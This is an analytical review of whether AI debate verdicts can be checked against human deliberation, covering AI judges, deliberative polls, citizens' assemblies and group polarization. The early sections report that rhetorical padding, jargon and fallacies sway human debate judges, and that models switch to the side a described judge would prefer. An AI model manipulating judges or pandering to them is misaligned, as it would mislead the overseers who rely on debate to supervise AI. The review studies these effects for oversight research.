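Irving and colleagues' training plan relies on a model to judge most of the debates, so it matters whether AI judges respond to debate as people do. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% after it read debates. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, which could have been due to chance, and that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues think the stronger models had already learned many of the facts and so had little to gain.

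Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o the demographic details and COVID-19 beliefs of their human judges. After debates in which the debaters also knew these details, GPT-4o was right 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the human judges.

For checking verdicts against deliberation, though, an AI judge's accuracy matters less than whether it gives the same verdicts as people. After debates on the same claims, GPT-4o without a profile agreed with the human judges 67.9% of the time. Each was right about 70% of the time, so they would have agreed about 58% of the time if their errors had been independent. Even if people's quick verdicts matched their deliberated views, a model's verdicts might not match those views. Neither team tested a model trained specifically to predict human verdicts, which might agree with people more often.

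### Rhetoric that moves verdicts

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested how easily a debater can win by presentation alone. For each of four detective stories with known solutions, they had one AI system accuse the culprit and another accuse an innocent suspect. They then rewrote one side's arguments by making them longer, adding jargon, adding logical fallacies, or using information from early in the debate to anchor later judgments. Each of 369 people read one debate and said who they thought the culprit was.

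Some debates were rewritten to favour the side accusing the culprit, and others to favour the side accusing the innocent suspect. On average, the rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side it favoured (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant on its own, so it isn't clear which of them work.

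Two features of the design probably made the effect larger than it would be in an ordinary debate. Liu and colleagues kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one of six AI models in the intended direction and none in the other. They also left the opponent's turns unchanged, so the opponent could not point out padding or fallacies in the new arguments, which AI debate relies on opponents to do.

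Some evidence suggests that pointing out the manipulation would help people resist it. The 88 participants who correctly identified the manipulated side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. But Liu and colleagues asked about bias only after the verdict, so people who had already rejected a side may have been more willing to call it biased.

Judges were also right more often when the culprit's accuser spoke first (63%) than when it spoke second (41%). In Carro and colleagues' moral debates, the AI judge favoured the second speaker instead. But the speaking order was fixed within each story, so the comparison is between two pairs of stories, and the culprit may just have been easier to spot in one pair.

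### Why success on facts does not carry over

The factual experiments suggest that debate helps largely by bringing out evidence. In Rahman and colleagues' study, AI raters found that debaters cited conflicting evidence on about two-thirds of claims, and emotional appeals were rare. Carro and colleagues suspect that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. In the detective stories, people whose explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, against 46% for the others, but their focus on evidence may not be why they were right.

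In a debate about the voting age, evidence can help judges only on factual questions, such as turnout among young voters. If debate helps judges by giving them evidence, it may help least on the parts of a policy question that have no known correct answer.

A judge's starting opinion also means something different on a question of value than on a question of fact. If a debate persuades a judge to give up a false belief about a virus, the experimenter can count the change as a corrected error. But if she starts out favouring a voting age of 18 because she thinks voting calls for some experience of adult life, that may be the opinion she would endorse after full consideration. A debate that changes her mind might have helped her reflect or might have manipulated her, and the experimenter can't tell which from the change in her answer.

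Debate also assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie. In a debate about the voting age, both systems might say only true things and defend positions that thoughtful people hold. The more skilful debater could then win, and its opponent would have no lie to expose.

These experiments still offer some support for using debate on policy questions. Most policy arguments contain factual claims, and a judge who gets those right has a better basis for weighing the rest. But the failures found in these experiments probably carry over to policy questions more easily than the successes. If padding and jargon can sway verdicts about a story that has a culprit, it would be surprising if they had no effect on questions that evidence can't settle.

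### Debates on moral questions

In a 2025 study, Carro and colleagues had four models debate 145 moral dilemmas and contested opinions, with a less capable model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as the judge. OpenAI's o3 won more than 70% of its debates when both sides wrote at the same time. This result shows that o3 was persuasive to this judge, but not that the positions it defended were better.

Before some of the debates, Carro and colleagues told a model about a judge whose outlook clashed with the model's own position, then asked which side it wanted to defend. For example, a model that had put duty ahead of retribution was told about a vindictive judge who favored vigilante justice. The models often switched to the side the judge would like, but rarely switched when given no description. If developers let debaters choose their own answers, as in Irving and colleagues' original game, both might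 choose the answer they expect the judge to prefer, and the debate might never take place. Developers can avoid this by assigning the sides.

The judge mostly gave the same answer to the same question, whoever was arguing. Across 24 verdicts on each question, with different debaters and the sides and order swapped, it picked its more common answer 84.5% of the time on average. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the judge's prior beliefs played a large part. But one side may have had the better case, since some of the dilemmas were fairly clear-cut. Knowing what most people conclude about each question after deliberating would help to choose between these explanations. The judge's consistency would be more reassuring if its usual answer matched theirs.

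In the study by Carro and colleagues, models won more often when they defended the position they already leaned towards. But when another model, GPT-5-chat, compared single arguments outside the debates, it rated those that went against the writer's own lean as clearer and more relevant. Carro and colleagues had no independent measure to show whether debate wins or argument ratings were the better guide to a sound position. Extended deliberation might help provide one.

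### The missing direct test

Searches found no study that ran AI debates and human deliberation on the same questions and compared the results. An unpublished one may exist, but for now there is no direct evidence on whether quick verdicts match the views people reach after deliberation.

Carro and colleagues' 2026 experiments come closest to testing a debate followed by deliberation. After people had read a debate and answered, groups of two to four discussed it with a neutral coordinator for three to ten minutes. Accuracy barely changed, going from 63.0% to 62.2%. Participants had all read the same 600 words, so they may have had little to teach each other. The questions were factual, and ten minutes of discussion without experts or a briefing is much closer to the quick verdict than to the deliberation that should check it.

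Carro and colleagues also calculated how accurate the groups would have been if they had simply voted after the debate. With each vote weighted by the judge's confidence, group decisions would have been correct 45.8% of the time before the debate and 65.3% after it. Most of this gain seems to come from the debate itself, because individual judges in the combined sample were correct 61.3% of the time after reading one. Voting is an easy way to make factual verdicts slightly more accurate, but it can't show whether the voters would keep their verdicts after a weekend's thought.

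Other work compares AI systems with deliberators instead of judges. A chapter in the collected volume *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) considers whether language models hold a coherent view of the arguments in a discussion and weigh trade-offs as human deliberators do. A model that does both could still, as a debater, lead people to verdicts they would later reject.

The simplest first step would be to repeat Hewitt and colleagues' experiment with debates instead of conversations. The proposals, poll results and travel control already exist, and a few thousand people could each read one debate and give a verdict and an opinion. This would show whether debates move average opinion in the same direction as deliberation does, and whether they do so more reliably than a chat with one AI system. It would not replace running both processes together, because it would still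 compare different people in different years. The researcher would also need to know how closely two deliberative polls on the same question agree, to judge how good a match to expect.

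## Whether deliberation gives the same answer twice

Suppose two deliberative polls on the voting age, held in the same month with similar people, end with 58% and 45% support for 16. A set of debate verdicts favouring 16 would match the first poll and contradict the second, so the debate's score would depend on which poll the researcher used. A reference standard should give nearly the same result when someone repeats it. A repeatable standard can still be wrong, like a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high. But the less two deliberations agree, the less a mismatch with either counts against a debate.

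A researcher can repeat a deliberation in three ways. She can compare small groups within one event, which shows how much the answer depends on who happened to sit together. She can hold separate events on the same question, where the experts, the briefing and that week's news may also differ. Or she can return to the same people later and see whether their views have changed.

### Different groups on the same question

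Small groups drawn from the same population can differ in opinion before they deliberate. If 55% of adults favour a voting age of 16 and the rest favour 18, about 36% of randomly drawn groups of 13 will start with a majority for 18. Discussion could reduce or widen these differences.

*Deliberating about Dollars* (Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade, 2000) reports a study of punitive damages, the money a court orders a wrongdoer to pay as punishment. The study used more than 500 mock juries with over 3,000 members in total, and compared jurors' own judgments before discussion with their jury's verdict. Individual jurors' dollar awards were erratic, and deliberation made the awards more erratic. The amount a defendant had to pay therefore depended heavily on which jury heard the case.

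Deliberation also pushed awards up. The typical jury awarded more than its median juror had wanted beforehand. Sunstein and colleagues attribute this to arguments for higher awards being more persuasive than arguments for lower ones. Repeating the deliberation with new juries would not expose this bias, because most of those juries would share it.

The results depended on how jurors expressed their judgments. When they rated how severe the punishment should be, deliberation made high ratings higher and low ratings lower. That need not make juries less predictable, because a case that most people consider serious could get a high rating from every jury. Dollar awards have no upper limit, and two equally angry juries may award very different sums. A question about the voting age that is answered on a scale from 0 to 10, or by choosing between 16 and 18, should avoid that particular problem.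 The mock jury results are a stronger warning for questions such as how much a government should spend.

### How many independent opinions a poll contains

How much information a poll loses because group members influence one another depends partly on the within-group correlation, ρ, which is the share of all the variation in opinion that lies between groups. It is 0 if people in the same group are no more alike than people in different groups, and 1 if everyone in a group gives the same answer. For groups of m people:

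design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Dividing the number of participants by the design effect gives the number of independent people who would provide an equally precise average. With 500 people in groups of 12 and a within-group correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 11 × 0.05 = 1.55, so the sample is equivalent to about 323 independent people. If opinion is evenly split, the margin of error rises from about 4.4 percentage points to 5.5.

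A correlation of 0.05 between group members' final ratings would be easy to overlook, but in groups of 12 it would reduce the effective sample size by more than a third. Suppose individuals' final ratings have a standard deviation of 3 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The group averages would have a standard deviation of about 0.87 if the ratings were uncorrelated, and about 1.08 with the correlation. The researcher should therefore calculate ρ from the group averages and publish it. With the same number of participants and the same correlation, smaller groups would lose less information, but they would also expose each person to fewer opinions.

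This calculation covers only differences between groups at one event. Everyone there hears the same experts, and if those experts leave out an important argument, every group may miss it. The same formula can show how much this could matter by treating the whole event as one large group. If 1% of the variation in final opinions depends on which event people attend, 500 people at one event would be worth about 83 independent people, even ignoring the small groups, and adding more participants could never raise this above 100. Two events of 250 people each would be worth about 143. A researcher who can afford 500 participants may therefore learn more by dividing them between two separately organised weekends.

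### The same jury on similar cases

A reconvened group may repeat its earlier verdict just to be consistent. *Can Online Juries Make Consistent, Repeatable Decisions?* (Hu, Whiting and Bernstein, 2021) partly avoids this problem. In its online experiment, people deliberated under pseudonyms. The researchers then brought the same jury together for a similar case but changed the names that members saw for one another, so that they wouldn't realise they had met before. Jurors might still remember their own opinions of the earlier case, but they couldn't tell that the person now disagreeing with them had also disagreed then.

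Hu and colleagues found that juries were as consistent as individuals. Combining members' opinions without deliberation gave less consistent results. Earlier research had suggested that juries would be inconsistent. If the first person to speak happens to favour one side, others may follow, so a different opening remark could lead the same people to a different verdict.

They conclude, in a passage quoted by the legal website JD Supra, that society's trust in groups is "well founded — but only when they deliberate." This goes further than the result, because the juries' consistency came partly from group polarization, in which discussion hardens the view most members already hold. Juries that start with the same prejudice could consistently reach the same wrong verdict.

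The experiment also doesn't show that different juries would agree. If discussion strengthens the initial majority, verdicts become more repeatable when the same people return, because the same side probably has the majority again. But a jury of new people may start with a different majority. If 36% of groups discussing the voting age start with a majority for 18, and discussion strengthens each group's initial majority, the groups will end up further apart than they began. That would fit both the mock juries' erratic dollar awards and the online juries' consistency, although the two experiments used different tasks and their results don't establish this explanation.

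### Three assemblies on electoral reform

Holding separate deliberations on the same question is expensive, and the best-known examples come from governments. *When Citizens Decide* (Fournier, van der Kolk and colleagues, 2011) compares three citizens' assemblies on how to elect a parliament. Each lasted almost a year, and the three recommended different systems.

| Assembly | Members | Existing system | Recommendation |
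|---|---|---|---|
| British Columbia, 2004 | 161 | First-past-the-post | Single transferable vote |
| Netherlands, 2006 | 140 | Proportional representation with party lists | Proportional representation with more open lists |
| Ontario, 2007 | 104 | First-past-the-post | Mixed member proportional |

Under first-past-the-post, each district elects the candidate with the most votes, so a party's share of seats can differ greatly from its share of votes. With a single transferable vote, voters rank candidates in districts that elect several members. A mixed member system keeps local representatives and adds others from party lists to bring each party's share of seats closer to its share of votes.

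The Dutch assembly's different answer is weak evidence about repeatability, because the assembly started with a different electoral system. As *Reforming the Electoral System of the Dutch Lower House of Parliament* explains, the Netherlands already treated the whole country as one constituency and divided seats between parties in proportion to their votes. The Canadian assemblies' main complaint, that seats didn't match votes, therefore hardly arose. Dutch voters chose individual candidates, but the order of each party's list largely decided who was elected. According to FairVote's *Electoral Reform in the Netherlands*, members finally had to choose between changing how seats were allocated and opening up the lists, and they chose to open up the lists.

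The assemblies' instructions differed less than their starting points. The Dutch government created its assembly by decree (*Instellingsbesluit Burgerforum Kiesstelsel*, 2006) and asked it to study various electoral systems and explain which was most suitable for the lower house. British Columbia's assembly had to study different models and decide whether the province needed a new one, according to Amy Lang. In Ontario, an all-party committee of the legislature had proposed criteria for judging electoral systems, which later shaped how assembly members compared them. Those criteria could have nudged Ontario's assembly towards a different answer, but none of the three assemblies was told which system to recommend.

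Comparing the two Canadian assemblies is more informative. They followed nearly the same programme of lectures and small-group discussion, then public hearings, then about six weekends of deliberation. *Second Thoughts on the First Citizens Assemblies* (French, 2012) reports that members spent an estimated 30 hours or more a month on this work. Both assemblies voted by large margins to replace first-past-the-post, but they disagreed about what to replace it with. Whether they gave the same answer therefore depends on how detailed the question is. A debate verdict in favour of replacing first-past-the-post would have matched both assemblies, but no verdict on the best alternative could have matched both.

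The provinces' histories may explain some of the disagreement. In British Columbia, one party had won the most votes in 1996 but lost the election, and in 2001 the main opposition party kept only two seats. Ontario's results had been less dramatic. Fournier and colleagues say the assemblies made different recommendations because their members "valued different objectives". If people in the two provinces want different things from an electoral system, both assemblies could have been right.

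French doubts that a second assembly in British Columbia, with the same resources, would have made the same choice as the first, and there is some reason for doubt. Most members of the public who spoke to the assembly about alternatives wanted the mixed member system that Ontario's assembly later chose, but the assembly members felt they knew more than the speakers and chose the single transferable vote. Another 161 people might have given the speakers more weight, or valued local representatives more. Different academics also taught the members in each province, and with only one assembly per province, nobody can separate the effects of the province, the teachers and chance.

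The researcher could test this by drawing one large sample from a single province and dividing it by lottery into two assemblies that meet at the same time. Using the same teachers for both would show how much the answer depends on the members, and adding a second pair with different teachers would show how much it depends on the teaching. This would cost several times as much as one assembly, which may be why governments don't do it.

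Votes without an assembly's preparation can be unstable too. British Columbia held two referendums on its assembly's proposal, and support fell from 57% in 2005 to 39% in 2009. This isn't a clean repeat either, because voters had different recent elections in mind each time. Still, the drop is a reason to compare deliberation's repeatability with that of the quick judgments it is supposed to check, rather than with perfect consistency.

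### Ten months after Dallas

America in One Room is useful for studying what happens to people's views after deliberation, because its organisers kept surveying both the participants and the comparison group. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) combines each person's ratings of the 26 most divisive proposals into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). Of the 523 participants, 491 answered again in July 2020, ten months after the weekend of deliberation.

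| Issue | Before | End of weekend | Ten months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 |
| Environment | 4.04 | 3.91 | 4.12 |
| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 |
| Health | 4.03 | 3.79 | 3.81 |
| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 |
| All 26 proposals | 4.14 | 3.87 | 4.05 |

About two-thirds of the overall change had disappeared by July. Opinions on health look like an exception, but Fishkin and colleagues compared participants with the untreated group and say the long-term effects on policy views seem to disappear. The warmer feelings between the parties had also faded considerably. Checking a debate against the July answers could therefore lead to a different conclusion than checking it against the answers from the end of the weekend.

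The one-year follow-up, in October 2020, asked about voting but not about the policies. Among participants, 59.5% intended to vote for Joe Biden and 31.3% for Donald Trump, a gap of 28.2 points. The gap in the comparison group was 3.8 points. Fishkin and colleagues suggest that the weekend made people more engaged citizens. By July, participants were following the campaign more closely than the comparison group, were more likely to think their opinions worth hearing, and knew more about which party controlled each house of Congress.

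Some of the voting gap probably existed before the weekend, when the comparison group was already more conservative and somewhat more Republican. To allow for this, Fishkin and colleagues modeled how the comparison group's characteristics and earlier opinions predicted their votes, then applied the model to the participants. The model predicted most participants' votes well but underestimated support for Biden among those with middling policy scores. This makes a lasting effect on voting more plausible, but it doesn't show that participants' policy views lasted, because choosing a president is a different question from whether to admit fewer refugees or raise the minimum wage.

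### Lasting views and sound views

A view can last because nobody challenges it, so holding the same view later doesn't show that a person endorses it on reflection. Suppose a woman comes to support a voting age of 16 during a deliberation because an expert gave a false figure for turnout among young voters. If she never learns of the mistake, she may give the same answer a year later. She may also keep her view because she has told her friends about it, or because her party has since adopted the policy.

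A view that fades may still have been sound when the person gave it. Fishkin and colleagues argue that a deliberative poll is meant to record what people think while the arguments are fresh. Afterwards, people forget some of those arguments and go back to their usual friends and news, which may present only one side. This defence is reasonable and fits an election year well. But a view would also fade if people had adopted it only to please their group. The facts may also have changed, as many did between September 2019 and July 2020, by which time the pandemic was under way. In that case, a person could have given different answers and been right both times.

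The follow-up surveys can't distinguish these explanations, but an experiment could help. Ten months after a deliberation on the voting age, a researcher could give a random half of the participants the original briefing to reread and the other half a text on an unrelated subject. She would do the same with people who had never deliberated, to see how much the briefing alone changes opinions. If the briefing moves the former participants back towards their weekend answers, and moves them much further than it moves the newcomers, forgetting probably explains much of the change. If they remember the arguments and still prefer the view they held before deliberating, the researcher should ask why. A participant who cites something she has learned since the weekend may have improved on her answer from then. If she says instead that she went along with her group, that is a reason to distrust the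 weekend answer.

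## Group polarization and conformity

A participant who goes along with her group distorts only her own answer, but if many members do so, or if they mostly hear arguments for what they already believed, the group's average can move for reasons that have little to do with the merits. Critics of deliberation worry in particular about group polarization, in which a group's average opinion moves further towards the extreme it already leaned to, and homogenization, in which opinions within the group become less spread out. In everyday politics, "polarization" means two camps moving apart, but here a single group can polarize while its members come to agree completely, for example if all of them go from mildly to strongly favouring a voting age of 16.

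### How discussion makes a group more extreme

The best-known warning comes from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who calls group polarization one of the most robust patterns in deliberating groups (*Deliberative Trouble?*, 2000). He asks why we should think discussion improves people's views if it pushes them further in whatever direction they already leaned.

The earliest evidence came from questions about risk. After discussion, 12 of 13 groups of management students chose riskier options than their members had chosen alone. Other researchers then found questions that made groups more cautious, such as whether to board a plane despite severe abdominal pain. The direction of the shift depended on which way members leaned at the start, and groups that started near the middle of the scale moved little.

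One explanation for group polarization is that a group's pool of arguments reflects its members' opinions. Suppose nine of twelve people lean towards a voting age of 16 and three towards 18, and each contributes a different argument for her own side. Everyone hears nine arguments for 16 and three for 18. Even if the arguments are equally good and everyone weighs them fairly, most members will probably finish more convinced of 16 because the sample of arguments they heard was lopsided.

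People also want approval, from others and from themselves. A woman who thinks of herself as keener than most on young people's rights may find that she is only average in this group. To keep seeing herself that way, she has to move further towards 16. In one experiment that Sunstein cites, people shifted towards risk after simply learning one another's positions, though only about half as far as people who also discussed them. He points out that this doesn't prove they wanted approval, because other people's positions are also evidence about what is right.

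*On a Danger of Deliberative Democracy*, a short essay by Sunstein, argues that learning that others share their view can also make people more confident in it, and that more confident people take more extreme positions. Sunstein cites experiments reported by Robert Baron and colleagues in 1996, in which merely hearing that others agreed made people's views more extreme.

An organiser would respond differently to each of these. A balanced briefing adds the missing arguments, and private questionnaires reduce the reward for pleasing the group. Neither stops a member from noticing that most of the others agree with her, so the organiser would also have to discourage people from saying which side they are on.

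Unlike polarization, simple conformity towards a group's average would make opinions more alike without moving that average. The psychologist Solomon Asch showed how strong conformity can be by asking people to match the length of a line after others, secretly working for him, had all given an obviously wrong answer. Errors rose from under 1% to 36.8%. They fell by three-quarters when one other person gave the right answer, and Sunstein reports that people erred far less when they could answer privately.

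Asch's participants exchanged no reasons, so his results are weak evidence about deliberation, but the effect of a single ally matters for how organisers form groups. If 45% of adults favour a voting age of 18, someone with that view in a random group of 13 has less than one chance in a thousand of being its only supporter there. The chance rises to 28% if only 10% of adults hold the view.

### The Colorado experiment

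Sunstein later ran his own experiment on like-minded groups with David Schkade and Reid Hastie, which Sunstein (2009) dates to 2005. Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007) report in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* that 63 Colorado citizens took part. Some groups came from Boulder, which leans liberal, and others from Colorado Springs, which leans conservative. All the groups discussed civil unions for same-sex couples, affirmative action and global warming.

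The liberals became more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives more conservative. An earlier version of the paper, by Sunstein, Schkade and Hastie (2006), reports that these shifts significantly widened the division between the two cities, while opinions within the groups became more alike.

Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2010) add in *When Deliberation Produces Extremism*, a later article on the experiment, that even anonymous statements of opinion became more extreme and more alike. Members were therefore probably not just agreeing in public to avoid an argument. They seem to have changed their minds, at least for the moment, and a private questionnaire at the end would have recorded the new opinions as sincere.

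The experiment was small and included no mixed groups, so it can't show that mixing the two cities would have prevented the shift. It is still a serious reason to be careful about who deliberates together. Someone who wanted a reference answer on civil unions would have found Boulder and Colorado Springs further apart after deliberation than before, with no reason to trust one city's answer over the other's.

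Other experiments suggest that having opposing views in the same group does reduce polarization. Sunstein describes a study in which discussion moved opinion towards the centre in six-person groups with three people from each extreme. In another study, opposed subgroups converged most on obscure facts (such as how far below sea level Sodom lies), less on preferences (such as basketball or football), and least on prominent public questions (such as capital punishment).

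A mixed group can still become more extreme if one side has an advantage in argument, as jurors who want higher punitive damages seem to have. In *On a Danger of Deliberative Democracy*, the mock juries were mixed, yet 27% of them awarded at least as much as the highest amount any member had wanted before deliberating.

The wider literature is divided on whether deliberation increases or reduces polarization. *Beyond Polarization* cites a 2023 review by Caluwaerts and colleagues in which eighty papers split roughly evenly between the two findings. Part of the trouble is that researchers define polarization differently, and another review listed nine definitions. Researchers also disagree about what individual studies showed, so counting citations on each side won't settle much. For example, *Beyond Polarization* lists a 2015 Finnish study by Grönlund, Herne and Setälä among those in which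 deliberation can make polarization worse, while Luskin and colleagues list it among those with results broadly like their own.

### What happened in 21 deliberative polls

Luskin and colleagues assembled much more data, from 21 deliberative polls with 5,736 participants in 372 small groups. Sixteen of the polls were held face to face and five online. Eleven were American, five were British, and the rest took place in the European Union, China, Australia and Bulgaria. The polls covered 139 policy issues, and each group discussed several, which gave 2,601 combinations of a group and an issue.

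For each combination, Luskin and colleagues measured opinion on a scale from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as neutral. Homogenization is the fall in the standard deviation of opinion within the group:

H = standard deviation before − standard deviation after

Polarization is the movement of the group's average towards the nearer extreme:

P = (average after − average before) × S

S is 1 if the group started above 0.5 and −1 if it started below. Suppose a group's average support for a voting age of 16 goes from 0.60 to 0.66, while the standard deviation falls from 0.25 to 0.20. Then H is 0.05 and P is 0.06. A group that goes from 0.40 to 0.34 also has a P of 0.06, because it also moved away from neutral. If it had gone from 0.40 to 0.46, P would be −0.06, which Luskin and colleagues call moderation.

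| Measure | Average | Share of combinations above zero |
|---|---|---|
| Homogenization (H) | 0.013 | 59.5% |
| Polarization (P) | −0.022 | 45.4% |

Opinions within groups became slightly more alike, and group averages moved slightly towards the middle. Luskin and colleagues illustrate how small these effects are with an imaginary group of twenty. If one member moves from 0.2 to 0.3 and another from 1 to 0.9, that alone makes H (convergence) 0.015. If five members lower their answers by 0.1 each and the group started above neutral, P (polarization) is −0.025. The groups also did not consistently move towards the views of their socially advantaged members.

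These averages are small even though people did change their minds. The average opinion of a poll's participants on an issue changed by 0.092, and individual answers changed by 0.203, counting movement in either direction. On a scale from 0 to 10, that is nearly one point for the average and two points for a typical person, although some of the individual movement must be because people answer inconsistently when asked twice. Luskin and colleagues compare these changes to a five-point scale on which 40% of people move one way, half of them by one step and half by two, while 24% move one step the other way.

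Two of the four authors, Robert Luskin and James Fishkin, have worked on deliberative polling for decades, and Fishkin developed it. Their interpretation therefore needs close examination, though they have made the data available for others to reanalyse. Sunstein, who has his own theory to defend, accepts their basic finding, and wrote in 2000 that groups in deliberative polls don't polarize systematically. Some majorities did grow, and support for more legal pressure on fathers to pay child support rose from 70% to 85%. But group polarization would not predict two other changes. Support for making divorce harder to get rose from 36% to 57%, and in a British poll the share who thought prison an effective way to prevent crime fell from 57% to 38%.

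### Why Colorado and the polls differ

The most obvious difference is that the Colorado groups were like-minded, whereas deliberative polls mix people at random. The polls also give participants a balanced briefing, so the arguments they consider don't depend only on who is in their group.

The polls also don't require a joint decision, and organisers discourage people from saying which policy they favour before the end. Participants can discuss how a lower voting age would affect turnout without first saying whether they favour 16 or 18. Luskin and colleagues think this matters a good deal. When a group has to reach consensus, its members become more alike because the task requires it, so their agreement is neither surprising nor informative. The researchers accept that other kinds of deliberation sometimes produce strong polarization and homogenization.

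None of these features seems sufficient alone. Anonymous answers didn't prevent polarization in Colorado. Sunstein notes that groups polarize even when they don't expect to make a joint decision, though he thinks they may polarize less. The mock juries were mixed and still became more extreme. Deliberative polls could avoid polarization because of the combination of features, or mostly because of the balanced briefing. Luskin and colleagues say there is little systematic evidence on individual features.

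A researcher could separate the effects of group composition and pressure to agree by varying both in one experiment. She would randomly assign people to like-minded or mixed groups, and tell half of the groups of each kind that they must agree on a voting age. Everyone would get the same briefing and give their own answer privately before and after the discussion. If like-minded groups polarized even when they didn't have to agree, their composition would be the cause. If members' answers became more alike only in the groups that had to agree, she would have reason to treat an assembly's unanimity with caution.

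Sunstein points out a drawback of the balanced briefing. If 80% of people favour a policy and the briefing gives equal space to both sides, most participants will meet more new arguments against their view than for it. Large majorities should then shrink towards half, and Sunstein thinks this happened on many questions in the polls. The shift might correct for a one-sided public debate. But if 80% was already close to what people would conclude after full consideration, the briefing would have made the group too moderate. The slight moderation that Luskin and colleagues found could be either a correction or an error.

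### When a more extreme average is an improvement

A positive P shows the direction in which a group moved, but not whether the group got better or worse. The group that moved from 0.60 to 0.66 has a P of 0.06 whether it moved toward or away from its members' full-consideration attitudes, the ones they would hold with unlimited information and reflection. If those attitudes average 0.70, the group's distance from them fell from 0.10 to 0.04. If they average 0.50, the distance rose from 0.10 to 0.16.

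Luskin and colleagues explain how deliberation could make opinions either more moderate or more extreme. One-sided news and like-minded friends tend to push opinions towards the extremes, so careful thought should moderate them. Ignorance and inattention tend to keep opinions near the middle, because people who have never considered a question often give a neutral answer. Someone who had never considered the voting age might sensibly go from 0.5 to 0.8 after learning about it. Deliberation could also change how much people differ. Sharing information should make the opinions of people with similar values more alike if they disagree only because they have different information, but good deliberation should drive them apart if they agree only because none of them has thought about the question.

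Sunstein doesn't think extremism is always bad. He credits discussion among like-minded people with helping to develop the civil rights movement and feminism, whose supporters might never have worked out their positions in a general meeting. But he worries that the same process would work just as well for a hate group.

Polarization is more troubling when similar groups move in opposite directions. Suppose an organiser divides people into groups at random, and by chance one group's average starts at 0.60 and another's at 0.40. After discussion, the averages are 0.66 and 0.34. Because the division was random, the two groups' full-consideration averages should be about the same. At least one group has therefore moved away from that common average, and both have if it lies between 0.37 and 0.63. A researcher can check for this without knowing anyone's full-consideration attitude, by measuring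 whether the groups' averages are further apart after discussion than before. If they are, chance differences in membership are probably driving the answers.

### Does a near-zero average mean good deliberation?

Luskin and colleagues use the averages of H and P as a rough test of what drove the discussions. They argue that if social pressure did, both averages should be well above zero. If participants mainly weighed the merits, polarization and moderation should each occur about half the time, and both averages should be near zero. The observed averages are near zero, so they infer that the discussions were probably quite deliberative.

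The prediction about weighing the merits is the weak point. It holds only if the influences that push opinions outwards are about as strong as those that keep them near the middle. Luskin and colleagues call this rough balance the "safest guess" because they see little reason to think either set of influences is much stronger. If most people's opinions on an issue are too moderate because they know little about it, good deliberation should polarize them, and a P of zero would mean that the deliberation hadn't done enough.

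The average P is close to zero only because some groups moved outwards and others inwards, and these movements cancelled. The size of P for any group is the size of the change in its average opinion. Since a poll's average opinion on an issue typically changed by 0.092, individual groups must typically have moved by about that much or more. Luskin and colleagues see this mix of movements as what one would expect from people following the arguments. It does count against the idea that groups routinely amplify their starting opinions, but it doesn't show that the arguments were good.

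A slanted briefing could produce the same pattern. Suppose the booklet exaggerates the benefits of voting at 16 and moves every group up by 0.1. Groups that started at 0.6 finish at 0.7, for a P of 0.1, and groups that started at 0.4 finish at 0.5, for a P of −0.1. With equal numbers of each, the average P is zero, although the booklet has misled everyone in the same direction. The spread within each group needn't change either, so H could also be zero.

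Two effects could also cancel out within one group. Members might become more extreme because they heard mostly one side, then soften their answers because they had grown fond of someone who disagreed. The group's average would hardly move, so the researcher would see neither effect.

Chance errors in the survey answers also make P harder to interpret, because they push it downwards. Suppose a group's steady opinion is exactly neutral, at 0.50, but its members happen to average 0.53 on the first survey. Their expected average on the second is 0.50, which counts as moderation of 0.03. A return to 0.50 from a first average of 0.47 would count as moderation too. Some of the −0.022 is therefore probably due to chance, and it could be masking a little real polarization.

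Homogenization has a similar problem, because opinions can become more alike when people just answer a survey twice. *Beyond Polarization*, a 2026 analysis of online deliberative polls, compares participants with people who answered both surveys but received no briefing and joined no discussion. In a 2022 poll across 32 countries, with more than 6,000 people in each group, the variance of opinion (the square of the standard deviation) fell in the comparison group on 69 of 71 questions, typically by 6.8%. For a group that starts with a standard deviation of 0.245, a fall of that size would give an H of about 0.008, more than half of the 0.013 that Luskin and colleagues found. The surveys differed, so the comparison is rough, but discussion may explain little of the slight homogenization in the 21 polls.

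Strong and regular polarization would be a good reason to distrust a deliberation as a reference. Its absence removes that worry, but a researcher still needs evidence that the participants were well informed and that the briefing was fair.

### Did people rethink, or move together?

*Beyond Polarization* proposes a measure that might separate conformity from real reconsideration. If everyone moves halfway to the group's average, the spread of opinion shrinks but the order stays the same, so the person who most favoured a voting age of 16 still favours it most. If people reconsider individually, some early supporters should end up favouring it less than some early sceptics. The paper calls this reordering opinion mixing and measures it with Kendall's τ, which equals 1 if every pair of participants keeps its order and falls as more pairs swap.

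In the 2022 poll, the median τ was 0.248 for people who deliberated and 0.296 for the comparison group. On 69 of the 71 questions, τ was lower for those who deliberated. A 2023 poll on generative AI gave similar results, with medians of 0.327 and 0.385. In the 2022 poll, variance rose on 28 questions among people who deliberated, compared with two in the comparison group. Discussion therefore widened some disagreements and narrowed others, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that everyone simply conforms.

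The difference in mixing is very consistent but not large. In the 2022 poll, a τ of 0.248 means that about 38 in 100 pairs swapped order, compared with 35 in 100 for people who only answered twice. Most of the mixing therefore had nothing to do with deliberation, and much of it may have come from careless answering.

Conformity can also produce mixing, because the paper compares everyone in a poll, not just people in the same small group. Suppose one small group contains people at 2 and 6, and another has people at 5 and 9. If each person moves halfway to her own group's average, the first pair end at 3 and 5 and the second at 6 and 8. The person who started at 6 now ranks below the person who started at 5, so τ falls even though nobody weighed an argument. Calculating τ separately within each group would avoid this, but the estimates would be noisier with so few people in each.

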